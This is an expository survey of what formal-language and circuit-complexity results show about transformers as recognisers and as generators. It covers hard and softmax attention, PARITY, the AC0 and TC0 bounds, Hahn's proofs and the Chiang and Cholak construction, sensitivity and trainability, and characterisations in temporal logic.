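# Transformers as language recognisers and as language generators: what formal expressivity results show

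## What it means for a transformer to recognise or to generate a language

A transformer, the type of neural network behind essentially all large language models today, turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors. Theoretical computer scientists study what transformers can compute in principle, usually by treating a problem as a set of strings and asking whether some transformer can tell the strings in the set from all others. A transformer used this way is a recogniser (some authors say acceptor or classifier). It takes a complete string and outputs yes or no. A chatbot uses a transformer as a generator, also called an autoregressor or a language model. A generator takes the beginning of a string, assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, and so produces a string one symbol at a time.

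Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* that most of the theorems concern recognisers, although transformers are mostly used in practice as generators. The theorems are also about expressivity, meaning whether some setting of the network's weights recognises or generates the language. Whether training would find that setting is a separate question, which Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) call trainability in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*

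### Strings, languages and three examples

An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a formal language is any set of strings. In a working language model, the alphabet is the vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Theorists mostly use alphabets of two or three symbols.

A language is regular if it can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton reads a string from left to right, updates its state at each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. Regular expressions describe the same languages, building them from single symbols by union, concatenation and the Kleene star, which means "repeat zero or more times". The star-free languages are a smaller family, which *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes as the languages of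 regular expressions "with complement but without the Kleene star". The complement of a language contains every string not in it. Star-free languages are also those recognised by automata that cannot count in cycles, meaning that there is some number k such that, from any state, reading any string k times in a row leads to the same state as reading it k + 1 times.

PARITY, the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s, is regular but not star-free. Two states are enough to recognise it, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", and each further 1 flips between them for ever, so no k passes the test. (Strobl and colleagues define PARITY with an odd number of 1s. Swapping yes and no turns one version into the other.)

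The language (ab)* contains the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on. Although its usual notation uses a star, the language is star-free. It consists of exactly the strings over a and b that do not begin with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb, and one can write each condition using only complement, union and concatenation.

The language of balanced brackets, which contains (())() but not )(, is harder. No finite automaton can recognise it, because brackets can be nested to any depth and the automaton has a fixed number of states. With one type of bracket, a single counter is enough. With two types, a recogniser must also track the type of the last unclosed bracket, since ([]) is balanced and ([)] is not. These are the Dyck languages. Chomsky and Schützenberger showed in 1963 that every context-free language can be obtained from a Dyck language by intersecting it with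 a regular language and then replacing symbols. If the nesting depth is capped at a fixed number, the language becomes regular, and even star-free.

### A single pass through the network

Given an input of n symbols, a transformer replaces each symbol with its embedding, a vector of d numbers, and adds a position encoding, a second vector that depends only on the position. Without some information about order, the network could not distinguish ab from ba. The original 2017 transformer used sines and cosines of the position number i. Theoretical papers have also used i itself, i/n, 1/i, or the alternating sequence (−1)ⁱ, which marks each position as odd or even.

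The next step is attention, the only one that moves information between positions. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Position i's score for position j is the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ divided by the square root of the key's dimension. A weighting function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix.

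The theorems assume different weighting functions. Suppose the scores for four positions are 2, 5, 5 and 1. Softmax attention, which actual language models use, exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of roughly 0.02, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.01. Every position keeps some weight. Average-hard attention gives no weight to positions below the maximum and splits the weight evenly among those that reach it, which gives 0, ½, ½, 0. Unique-hard attention selects one position, so it needs a rule for ties. The leftmost rule gives 0, 1, 0, 0 and the rightmost rule gives 0, 0, 1, 0. The choice of tie-breaking rule changes which languages a network can recognise.

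Hard attention is a simplification that makes proofs easier, but it is not obvious how far it misleads. Merrill and co-authors argued in 2021 that average-hard attention is a realistic approximation to trained networks. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that softmax attention can simulate most hard variants using position encodings or similar devices.

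A network that generates text also needs future masking, which sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity. Those positions get zero weight, so position i attends only to positions up to and including i (or, under strict masking, only to positions before i). The vector at position i therefore depends only on the first i symbols.

Several attention heads do this in parallel, and the network adds the sum of their outputs to the vector at that position. A feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets negative entries to zero, applies a second matrix and constant vector, and adds the result to the layer's input. Real networks also rescale the vectors, a step called layer normalisation. Some proofs leave it out, though Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that it can change expressivity drastically depending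 on how one models it.

Attention and the feed-forward layer together make up one layer of the transformer. The last layer outputs n final vectors, h₁ to hₙ, which completes the single pass. The number of layers is constant, so a string of a million symbols goes through as many layers as a string of ten.

The remaining assumption is precision, the number of bits used for each number inside the network. Exact real numbers can hold unlimited information, which can make a network look more powerful than any machine could be. A fixed number of bits is closer to real hardware, but it cannot represent the small attention weights that can arise on long inputs. A position that attends evenly to n others gives each a weight of 1/n. With ten bits after the binary point, the smallest positive number is 1/1024, so at n = 5000 every weight rounds to zero and the average becomes zero. Many papers therefore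 let precision grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, which leaves room to represent 1/n and adds only a small fixed number of bits each time the input doubles.

### Two ways to read the output

A recogniser uses only one of the final vectors, normally the last. It takes a weighted sum of the entries, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·hₙ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

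The transformer accepts the string if p, a number between 0 and 1, is at least ½, and rejects it otherwise. How far p is from ½ makes no difference. A transformer recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string, regardless of length.

A generator uses all the final vectors. It needs two extra symbols, a start marker in front of the string and an end symbol, EOS, that may come after it. From each vector hᵢ it computes a distribution over the next symbol, EOS included, typically softmax(Whᵢ + b). Masking is what makes this a real prediction, since hᵢ contains no trace of the symbols still to come. The probability of a whole string follows from the chain rule:

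Pr(w₁…wₙ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁) × Pr(EOS | w₁…wₙ).

Many papers leave out the last factor for brevity, which Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) call an error in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*. Even with that factor, the probabilities of all finite strings need not add up to 1. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues give the example of a coin whose first toss is heads or tails with equal probability. After heads, every toss is heads. After tails, each further step is either tails again or the end of the string, with equal probability. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, but those of all finite strings add up to only ½, because the infinite run of heads has probability ½. Yang and colleagues rule this out by definition. They require the probabilities of all finite continuations to add up to 1 from every beginning, so their generators have no dead ends or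 endless loops.

A softmax generator defines a distribution over strings, and reading a *language* off that distribution takes some care. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic, a softmax generator whose probabilities sum to 1 over finite strings has every string in its support, the set of strings with positive probability. One remedy is to have the generator mark each symbol as allowed or forbidden at every step, instead of giving it a probability. It then generates the strings whose every step it allows, including the ending. Such a generator must decide at each step whether the string so far plus the proposed symbol is a prefix of some string in the language. Another remedy, which Strobl and colleagues trace to work by Yao and co-authors in 2021, is to set a threshold ε and define the language as the set of strings in which each symbol has probability at least ε given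 the symbols before it. One network can then generate several languages, depending on ε.

### The string abab under both readings

Yang and colleagues use (ab)* as a test case, and it shows the difference between the readings on a small scale. As a generator, the network needs to know only the most recent symbol. At the start, or after a b, the string may continue with a or stop. After an a, only b may follow. With equal chances wherever there is a choice, and an output function that permits exact zeros, the steps for abab are these:

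| String so far | Pr(a) | Pr(b) | Pr(EOS) | What comes next in abab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | ½ | 0 | ½ | a |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | b |
| ab | ½ | 0 | ½ | a |
| aba | 0 | 1 | 0 | b |
| abab | ½ | 0 | ½ | EOS |

The product is ½ × 1 × ½ × 1 × ½ = ⅛. In general, m copies of ab have probability (½)ᵐ⁺¹, and these probabilities sum to 1 over all m ≥ 0. The transformer needs no attention, because the embedding of the current symbol determines each row.

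Recognising the same string is harder because the decision depends on the last vector alone. If that vector encodes only "the current symbol is b", it is identical for abab and bbab, so attention has to carry information about earlier symbols to the last position. Two layers are enough with rightmost-hard attention and strict masking. In the first layer all scores are equal, so the tie rule selects the position immediately before, and each position copies the symbol it finds there. The feed-forward layer then flags any position where the copied symbol and the current one form a forbidden pair: aa, bb, or the start marker followed by b. In the second layer flagged positions get the highest score, so the last position attends to a flagged position if there is one before it. The network accepts if neither the last position nor any earlier one is flagged and the string is empty or ends in b.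 It therefore accepts abab, whose pairs are start–a, ab, ba and ab, and rejects abba, whose third pair is bb.

The generator does not need this search because the chain rule multiplies the probabilities of all the steps together, outside the network. One forbidden step contributes a factor of zero, which makes the whole product zero.

### Complexity classes as a yardstick

Theorists gauge the general power of recognisers by comparing them with circuits. A circuit takes n input bits and passes them through logic gates, wired without loops, to a single output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps it takes if gates work in parallel whenever they can. Each circuit handles one input length, so a language needs a family of circuits, one for each n. Theorists usually also require uniformity, meaning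 that a simple procedure must produce the circuit for any given n. Without this requirement, one could wire the right answer for each length into the family and recognise even languages that no computer program can decide. The comparison suits transformers because a fixed number of layers resembles a fixed circuit depth.

The weakest class relevant here is AC0. Its circuits have constant depth and polynomial size, and are built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. The language (ab)* is in AC0 because separate gates can test all neighbouring pairs at once and one further gate can combine the results. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that PARITY is not in AC0. Their method fixes most of the input bits at random and shows that little of the circuit remains.

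TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. Padding the inputs with constants turns such a gate into a test for "at least j ones", for any j. A TC0 circuit can then compute PARITY by checking for each even j whether there are at least j ones but not j + 1, and combining the answers with an OR. TC0 also contains balanced brackets, sorting, and multiplication and division of whole numbers.

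In NC1 each gate has at most two inputs, but depth may grow with the logarithm of n. An NC1 circuit can therefore simulate any finite automaton by combining neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on up a tree. The standard hard case is deciding whether a sequence of shuffles of five objects returns every object to where it began. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement, solves this, so the language is regular. Barrington showed in 1989 that it is nevertheless as hard as any language in NC1.

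The two remaining classes are defined using ordinary sequential machines. Logarithmic space, or L, contains the problems that a machine can solve with working memory proportional to log n, which is enough for a fixed number of counters or pointers into the input. A typical example is deciding whether two given points in an undirected graph are connected. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, including deciding whether a given context-free grammar can produce a given string.

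Each class contains the one before: AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P. Only the first inclusion is known to be strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026, list whether TC0 equals P as an open problem, and proving any later inclusion strict would settle it. Computer-found proofs settled other old problems in complexity theory over the following months, but Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), still described P versus NP as open in December and judged that the new proofs offered no technique for separating the traditional classes. Many results about what transformers cannot do therefore carry a condition such as "unless TC0 = NC1". Most experts expect the classes in these conditions to differ, in which case the results hold.

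### Upper bounds, lower bounds and growing inputs

An upper bound shows that every language a certain kind of transformer recognises lies in some class, so no setting of the weights lets such a transformer recognise a language outside it. A lower bound shows that some transformer recognises a particular language, or that each language in a class is recognised by some transformer, and the proof usually constructs the weights. When the two bounds match, they characterise exactly which languages that kind of transformer can recognise. These results hold only for the attention, masking, position encoding and precision that the proof assumes, and results that seem to contradict each other often rest on different assumptions. For example, Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers with leftmost-hard attention cannot recognise PARITY, and in 2022 Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer that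 does.

Both kinds of bound are claims about inputs of growing length. "Cannot recognise PARITY" means that no single network is correct at all lengths, though one could still be correct up to length 50, or up to a million. Strobl and colleagues argue that such theorems are relevant even though every real model has a maximum input length, because under a fixed maximum every language is finite and the distinctions between classes collapse, while the practical maximum keeps rising. They add that some predicted failures appear early, citing experiments in which transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The argument about maximum length is sound, but the experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, since Chiang and Cholak's construction means that the failure may lie in training rather than in what the network can express.

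Recognisers and generators share the same network body and final vectors, which is a reason to expect limits on recognisers to carry over to generators. But a generator gives probabilities for the next symbol at each step instead of accepting or rejecting a whole string. It also has to fix early symbols before the later ones exist, and it can write intermediate symbols and reread them (a chain of thought) before giving an answer. Any of these differences could increase or reduce what a transformer can express. Yang and colleagues find that the effect depends on the variant. With unique-hard attention and the rightmost rule, generators fail on PARITY just as recognisers do, while with the leftmost rule some languages can be generated but not recognised.

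## Why a single pass is bounded by constant-depth circuits

Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, theorists can prove upper bounds on what it can compute by converting it into a constant-depth circuit. For a given transformer and input length n, they build a circuit that gives the transformer's answer on every string of that length. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite Hao, Angluin and Frank, who in 2022 built small circuits for the operations inside a layer and connected them layer by layer. If each of L layers becomes a circuit of depth D and polynomial size, the full circuit has depth L × D. Neither L nor D depends on n, so the depth is constant and the size stays polynomial.

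Such a proof relies largely on lookup tables. A circuit can compute any function of b bits by using one AND gate for each of the 2ᵇ possible inputs and combining the results with ORs. With b = 3 log₂ n, this takes n³ AND gates, which is polynomial in n. An operation on a fixed number of vectors therefore needs only constant depth, as long as O(log n) bits (at most a constant multiple of log n) are enough to identify each vector. Dot products, exponentials and whole feed-forward layers are operations of this kind. Attention is harder because it combines n vectors at once, and the gates the circuit needs depend on the type of attention.

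### Why unique-hard attention needs only AC0

With unique-hard attention, O(log n) bits per vector are enough even if the vectors contain real numbers of unlimited precision. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, explain this by counting the vectors that can occur. Before the first layer, a vector depends only on a symbol and a position, so an alphabet of two symbols gives at most 2n vectors. A head with unique-hard attention copies information from one position, so each new vector depends on two old ones and there are at most (2n)² possibilities. After two layers there are at most (2n)⁴. For n = 100, these bounds are 200, 40,000 and 1.6 billion, and 31 bits are enough to number all the vectors, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ input strings. Extra heads and layers raise the exponent, but it doesn't depend on n, so the number of bits needed remains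 O(log n).

The circuit passes these index numbers around instead of the vectors. Tables prepared for each n give the score for each pair of vectors and the vector that results when one attends to the other. Position i attends to the leftmost position with the highest score. To find it, the circuit tests all positions j in parallel, using one AND gate over n comparisons for each j to check that its score is at least as high as every other score and strictly higher than every score to its left. An OR over all positions then outputs the index of the vector at the selected position. No step involves counting, so NOT, AND and OR gates are enough, and the recognised languages all lie in AC0. PARITY is not in AC0, so no transformer with unique-hard attention can recognise it.

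### Why averaging needs majority gates

Average-hard and softmax attention can make a vector depend on all n positions. The number of possible vectors may then double with each extra symbol, so an index that identifies one could need about n bits. The proofs instead limit the precision of each number to O(log n) bits, so that a table of polynomial size can still list all its possible values.

For one softmax head at one position, tables can compute the n scores and their exponentials. The circuit must then add up the n exponentials, add up the n values multiplied by their exponentials, and divide the second sum by the first. A table can do the division, but each sum combines n numbers, so the circuit uses majority gates for the sums. A number with c·log₂ n bits has at most nᶜ possible values, so once it is scaled to a non-negative whole number, a table can turn it into a block of nᶜ wires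 in which the number of 1s equals its value. The sum of all n numbers is then the total number of 1s, which majority gates can find with the same threshold tests that decide PARITY in TC0. The circuit has constant depth and polynomial size, so the whole head is in TC0.

AC0 is too small a class to bound a single pass. It does not contain MAJORITY, the language of binary strings with more 1s than 0s, but one layer of attention can recognise that language. If each 1 has value +1, each 0 has value −1, and the last position attends evenly to the whole string, the average is positive exactly when the string is in MAJORITY.

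Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved the TC0 bound for average-hard attention in 2022. Merrill and Sabharwal extended it to softmax attention with O(log n) bits in 2023. Kolaitis and Sengupta also credit a 2025 proof by Chiang. Future masking only removes terms from the attention sums, so the argument also covers a generator's prediction of a single next symbol.

Published upper bounds differ for softmax networks with a fixed number of bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta place these networks in AC0, while Strobl and colleagues report an upper bound in a logic with counting. The bounds can both hold, since one may be looser, but the rounding rule also matters. Strobl and colleagues observe that a network adding n numbers could round after every addition or only at the end. With three-bit numbers capped at 7, a running total of 1s stops at 7, and AC0 circuits can count that far. A network that kept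 exact sums and rounded only the final average could determine whether at least half the symbols are 1s, which AC0 circuits cannot do.

### Fixing symbols to control hard attention

Hahn gave the first proof that hard attention fails on PARITY in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019; journal version 2020). Hahn worked directly on the transformer rather than going through AC0, using a method similar to the one Furst, Saxe and Sipser used for circuits. Hahn fixes a small share of the input symbols to chosen values so that the output depends on very few of the symbols left free.

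In the first layer, a head's query at a given position depends on a single input bit, so it has only two possible values. For each value, Hahn ranks all positions by the highest score they could reach. If the top position reaches its highest score when its symbol is 1, then setting that symbol to 1 makes the head attend to this position whatever the rest of the string contains.

Doing this separately for every head could fix every symbol in the string, because each of the n positions has its own heads. Hahn therefore looks at the top k positions in each head's ranking and sets a small share of the string's symbols at random. If at least one of those k positions gets the symbol that maximises its score, the head cannot attend to any position ranked below it, which leaves at most k positions it can attend to. For large k, it is unlikely that none of a given head's k positions gets such a symbol.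 Fixing some symbols beforehand also ensures that each head shares its top k positions with only a limited number of other heads. The Lovász local lemma, a result from probability theory, then shows that at least one setting works for all heads at once.

Each first-layer vector now depends on a bounded number of free symbols. Hahn can therefore treat the first layer as part of the input and repeat the procedure on the second layer, then on each later layer. Afterwards, 90% of the symbols (or any other share below 100%) are still free, but the output depends on at most c of them, where c does not grow with n. On a long enough string, some free symbol has no effect on the output. Flipping that symbol changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings. The proof holds for any precision, weight sizes and feed-forward layers.

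The same method rules out recognising balanced brackets, even with one bracket type. Hahn first sets the opening fifth of the string to "(" and the closing fifth to ")", so that the free middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced. The method does not work against the language of strings containing only 1s, because a single 0 anywhere puts a string outside the language, and a head that attends to any 0 recognises the language.

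### The influence of one symbol under softmax

Softmax gives every position some weight, so fixing a few symbols cannot shut out the rest. Hahn showed instead that each symbol's influence shrinks as the string grows. If the weights of the network are fixed and the vectors bounded, all scores lie between −A and A for some number A. The largest weight that any position can receive is then

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)) ≤ e^(2A) / (n − 1).

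With A = 2, this is at most about 0.055 for n = 1000 and about 0.00055 for n = 100,000. Changing one symbol may greatly change the vector at its own position, but every other position receives that change multiplied by a weight of order 1/n. In the next layer, each of those positions again receives the large change with a weight of order 1/n, plus an average of changes that are already of order 1/n. The constants grow from layer to layer, but the number of layers is fixed, so the final vector at any other position changes by O(1/n).

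This argument requires the operations at each position to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in input. Its conclusion is also weaker than the one for hard attention. The transformer might still classify every string correctly, but its probabilities for neighbouring strings in and out of PARITY must move closer together, and so towards ½. Its cross-entropy, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over strings, therefore approaches 1 bit, the value for guessing.

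Hahn stated the softmax theorem for a transformer used as a generator rather than a recogniser. The transformer predicts the next symbol, or the end, of strings from a process that can stop only after an even number of 1s (PARITY). As the strings grow longer, its predictions become no better than those of a model that ignores the preceding symbols.

### A transformer that computes PARITY

Hahn's softmax result left open whether some transformer could get every answer right with a shrinking margin. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built one for PARITY, which they define as the set of strings with an odd number of 1s. The network has two layers and no masking, and it produces its answer at position 0, which holds a special symbol. The encoding of position i consists of i/n and (−1)ⁱ, where n is the length of the input including the special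 symbol.

Let k be the number of 1s. The first layer attends evenly to all positions, which gives every position the averages k/n and 1/n. The feed-forward layer at position i then computes

[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n,

which is 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise. The network has thus marked the position whose number equals the count of 1s, and it only remains to find out whether that position is odd or even. The second layer has two heads. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. For even n the difference is

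s = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · 2·tanh(c) / n²,

where c is a positive constant that sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. The sign of s is positive exactly when k is odd. A more complicated expression with the same property covers odd n.

For the string 10110, n is 6 and k is 3. With c = 1, s is about 0.042 and the transformer accepts with probability 0.511. At n = 1000, the probability for an accepted string is about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and tested it on strings sampled from lengths 1 to 1000. It classified all of them correctly, but the cross-entropy rose towards 1 bit, as Hahn's result implies.

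They could also remove the shrinking margin with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The division can scale s back up to a fixed size, however small s becomes. This operation is not Lipschitz continuous, so Hahn's argument no longer applies. But real implementations add a small constant ε inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Hahn's argument then applies again, and in their tests the cross-entropy again grew with length.

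Hahn's other assumption, that scores stay bounded as n grows, matters even for the simple language FIRST, the strings that begin with 1. If the first position has score c and all others score 0, the first position's weight is eᶜ/(eᶜ + n − 1), which goes to zero as n grows. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of length 10 and tested them on strings of length 1000, where the transformers did hardly better than guessing. When the researchers multiplied all attention scores by log n, the weight for c = 1 became n/(2n − 1), which is always above one half, and the trained networks reached perfect accuracy. The change did not help PARITY in the same way, because every position matters in PARITY.

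### Why training rarely finds such solutions

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train a transformer on PARITY with the same layer count, head count and position encoding as their hand-built network. Training failed under every setting they tried. They then started from the correct weights, varied the single parameter that computes k/n, and found that the error oscillated rapidly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts weights by following the slope of the error, so a slope that keeps reversing provides little guidance.

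Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that such fragility is unavoidable. They use a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that would change its answer, averaged over all strings of length n. This is n for PARITY, about √n for MAJORITY and 1 for FIRST. Layer normalisation can amplify its input by dividing by a small number. By their first theorem, either this amplification or the weights must grow with the input length for a function as sensitive as PARITY.

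The second theorem concerns small random changes to the weights. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the average squared change in a network's output is, for long inputs, at least its average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that is tiny for wide networks. For PARITY this bound is close to 1, which is the error a network would make by outputting 0 on every string. A random change to the weights, however small, therefore destroys the solution once the strings are long enough. For MAJORITY the bound goes to zero, so the theorem does not show that solutions are fragile in this way.

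Hahn and Rofin's experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and the plain average of the bits, at fixed lengths from 4 to 30, ten times for each combination. The networks that learned PARITY were more sensitive to changes in their weights at longer lengths. For the other functions, this sensitivity was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose with length. PARITY is therefore learnable at some short, fixed lengths, but learning it for all lengths would require finding the exact solution. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adds a related explanation: functions that depend on many bits jointly need larger weights, and the feed-forward layer has to approximate a rapidly oscillating function, which makes the error surface more sharply curved.

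The theorem describes the error surface, not the path that training takes across it. It holds for networks without masking, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether masked networks face the same limits. The theorem explains why transformers struggle with PARITY, which the circuit bounds cannot do because PARITY lies well inside TC0.

### The bounds side by side

The upper bounds depend little on the position encoding, because the circuit for inputs of length n can have the encodings built in. For uniform circuits, the encodings must also be easy to compute. Constructions of transformers that recognise particular languages usually need a specific encoding. "Exact" in the table means numbers of unlimited precision.

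| Attention | Precision | Position encoding | Result | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost-hard | exact | any | only AC0 languages, so neither PARITY nor balanced brackets | Hahn; Hao, Angluin and Frank |
| Average-hard | O(log n) bits | any that fits the precision | only TC0 languages | Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith |
| Average-hard | exact | none | recognises MAJORITY | Pérez and co-authors |
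| Softmax | fixed | any that fits the precision | only AC0 languages, depending on rounding | reported by Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Softmax | O(log n) bits | any that fits the precision | only TC0 languages | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax, Lipschitz layers | exact | any bounded encoding | confidence on PARITY falls to chance | Hahn |
| Softmax | exact | i/n and (−1)ⁱ | recognises PARITY | Chiang and Cholak |
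| Softmax combined with leftmost-hard | O(log n) bits | i/n, i/n³ and n | generates balanced brackets of any number of types | Yao and co-authors |

The rows on PARITY under softmax are consistent. The confidence of Chiang and Cholak's network without layer normalisation falls as n grows, as Hahn predicted, but the network still counts as a recogniser because only the side of ½ on which its output falls matters. It also needs precision that grows with n, so it does not conflict with the fixed-precision bound. With ten bits after the binary point and c = 1, the margin of 2·tanh(c)/n² rounds to zero from n = 56 onwards, even if every earlier step is exact. The rows on brackets differ in the attention used, since Hahn's proof assumes that every head is hard, while Yao and co-authors also use softmax heads.

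### Which limits are proved outright

The consequences of the AC0 bound are unconditional, because PARITY and MAJORITY have been proved to lie outside AC0. Most consequences of the TC0 bound depend on unproved separations. If TC0 differs from NC1, a softmax transformer with O(log n) bits of precision cannot evaluate nested formulas of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, or track a sequence of shuffles of five objects, even though the latter is a regular language. If TC0 differs from L, such a transformer cannot decide whether two points in an undirected graph are connected. If TC0 differs from P, it cannot decide in general whether a system of linear equations has a solution without negative numbers, or whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string.

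If TC0 equals NC1, the bound does not rule out any regular language. In Fortnow's judgement, the computer-found proofs of autumn 2026 brought no technique for separating such classes, so limits that assume TC0 and NC1 differ should still state that assumption.

At least one limit, however, is unconditional. Strobl and colleagues cite Allender's 1999 proof that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. The bound for softmax transformers with O(log n) bits also holds for uniform TC0, so these transformers cannot compute the permanent either.

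Studying transformers directly does not easily avoid the open questions about circuits. Hahn noted that proving that softmax transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy would separate a class of threshold circuits from NC1. But Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved without any unproved assumption that masked softmax transformers with L layers fail at a task that L + 1 layers can solve.

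The task is to apply L functions one after another. With L = 2, a prompt might contain a table of mayors by city and year, then a table of people and their home cities, then the name Ann, and finally the year 1990. The question is who was mayor of Ann's city in that year. Masking prevents the positions before the year from using it, so none of them can work out the answer in advance. Three layers are enough to answer the question. In the first, the position of "Ann" looks up her city. In the second, the final position copies the city from there, and in the third, it looks up the mayor.

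To show that L layers are too few, Chen and colleagues treat each part of the prompt as a player in a communication game with one round per layer. Messages travel only from earlier parts of the prompt to later ones. Their size depends on H·d·p, the number of heads times the dimension of each head times the bits of precision. If this product is small compared with the size of the tables, many different tables lead to the same messages. The proof builds a large collection of such tables layer by layer, until the collection contains two that require different answers to the same question. The final position produces the same output for both, so one of the answers is wrong.

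The theorem applies whenever H·d·p is at most n^(1/2^(4L)). A network of fixed width with O(log n) bits meets this condition once n is large enough, but the necessary lengths are enormous. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so at n = 1,000,000 the limit is about 1.06, and H·d·p is larger than that in any useful network. The theorem shows that each additional layer adds power, but it does not predict failures at realistic lengths. It is also a finer limit than the TC0 bound. For any fixed L, a constant-depth circuit can carry out the L lookups, so the task is in TC0 and the difficulty comes from the exact number of layers.

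The proof depends on masking. An unmasked transformer can solve the task with a number of layers proportional to log L. Chen and colleagues show that comparable lower bounds for unmasked networks would imply long-sought breakthroughs on threshold circuits. The unconditional bound therefore applies to the masked networks that generate text, but not to the unmasked ones that many recognition theorems assume.

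## Which languages a single pass can recognise exactly

Circuit classes give upper bounds on what a single pass can recognise, but do not identify exactly which languages it can recognise. For example, AC0 is an upper bound for unique-hard attention, but it includes many languages that some networks of this kind cannot recognise. For several types of masked transformer, researchers have found matching upper and lower bounds. They state these results in temporal logic, which describes what holds at different times, with the positions in a string serving as the times.

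### Formulas that look back along a string

A formula of past temporal logic is true or false at each position. The simplest formulas name a symbol, so the formula a is true wherever the string has an a. Larger formulas combine smaller ones with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and four operators refer to earlier positions:

- *Yesterday*: Y φ is true if φ is true at the position immediately before. At the first position it is false.
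- *Previously*: P φ is true if φ is true at some earlier position.
- *Historically*: H φ is true if φ is true at every earlier position. It means the same as ¬P ¬φ, and it is true at the first position, where there is nothing to check.
- *Since*: φ since ψ is true if ψ is true at some earlier position and φ is true at every position in between.

"Since" can replace the other three operators. P ψ is the same as "true since ψ". Y ψ is the same as "false since ψ", because "false" never holds, so there can be no positions between the current one and the one where ψ holds.

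A formula defines the language of strings in which it is true at the end. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, take the end to be an extra position, holding an end marker, after the last symbol. Other papers use the last symbol. On non-empty strings, this choice does not affect which languages the full logic can define, but it can matter when some operators are missing.

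With the end marker, one formula for (ab)* is

H C ∧ ¬Y a, where C = (a ∧ ¬Y a) ∨ (b ∧ Y a).

C is true at a symbol that fits the pattern: an a that does not directly follow an a, or a b that does. The formula requires every symbol to fit and the last one not to be an a. For abab and aab it gives these values:

| String | Position | Symbol | Y a | C | H C | H C ∧ ¬Y a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
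| abab | 1 | a | false | true | true | true |
| | 2 | b | true | true | true | false |
| | 3 | a | false | true | true | true |
| | 4 | b | true | true | true | false |
| | 5 | end | false | false | true | **true** |
| aab | 1 | a | false | true | true | true |
| | 2 | a | true | false | true | false |
| | 3 | b | true | true | false | false |
| | 4 | end | false | false | false | **false** |

The string abab is therefore in the language, but aab is not. Its second a breaks the pattern, which makes H C false at every later position.

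### Rightmost-hard attention matches the full logic

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that masked transformers with unique-hard attention recognise exactly the languages that temporal logic can define. These are the star-free languages, by theorems of Kamp (1968) and of McNaughton and Papert (1971). The result assumes strict masking and no position encodings. Heads may look forward or break ties by choosing the leftmost position, but heads that look back and choose the rightmost are enough. This is because Gabbay and co-authors (1980) proved that the temporal operator "since" alone can define every language that the logic can define when it also has operators for later positions.

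In the proof, the transformer built from a formula has one vector entry for each part of the formula, equal to 1 at positions where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. The embedding fills in the entries for symbols, and feed-forward layers compute "not" as 1 − x and "and" as max(0, x + y − 1). For "φ since ψ", a head gives score 1 to every earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false, and score 0 to the rest. The rightmost rule selects the latest position with score 1, and the head copies the value of ψ from there. If ψ is true at that position, φ has held ever since, so "true" is correct. If ψ is false there, φ has failed since the last time ψ was true, so "false" is correct. If no earlier position scores 1, ψ has never been true, and the head correctly copies "false" from the position just before.

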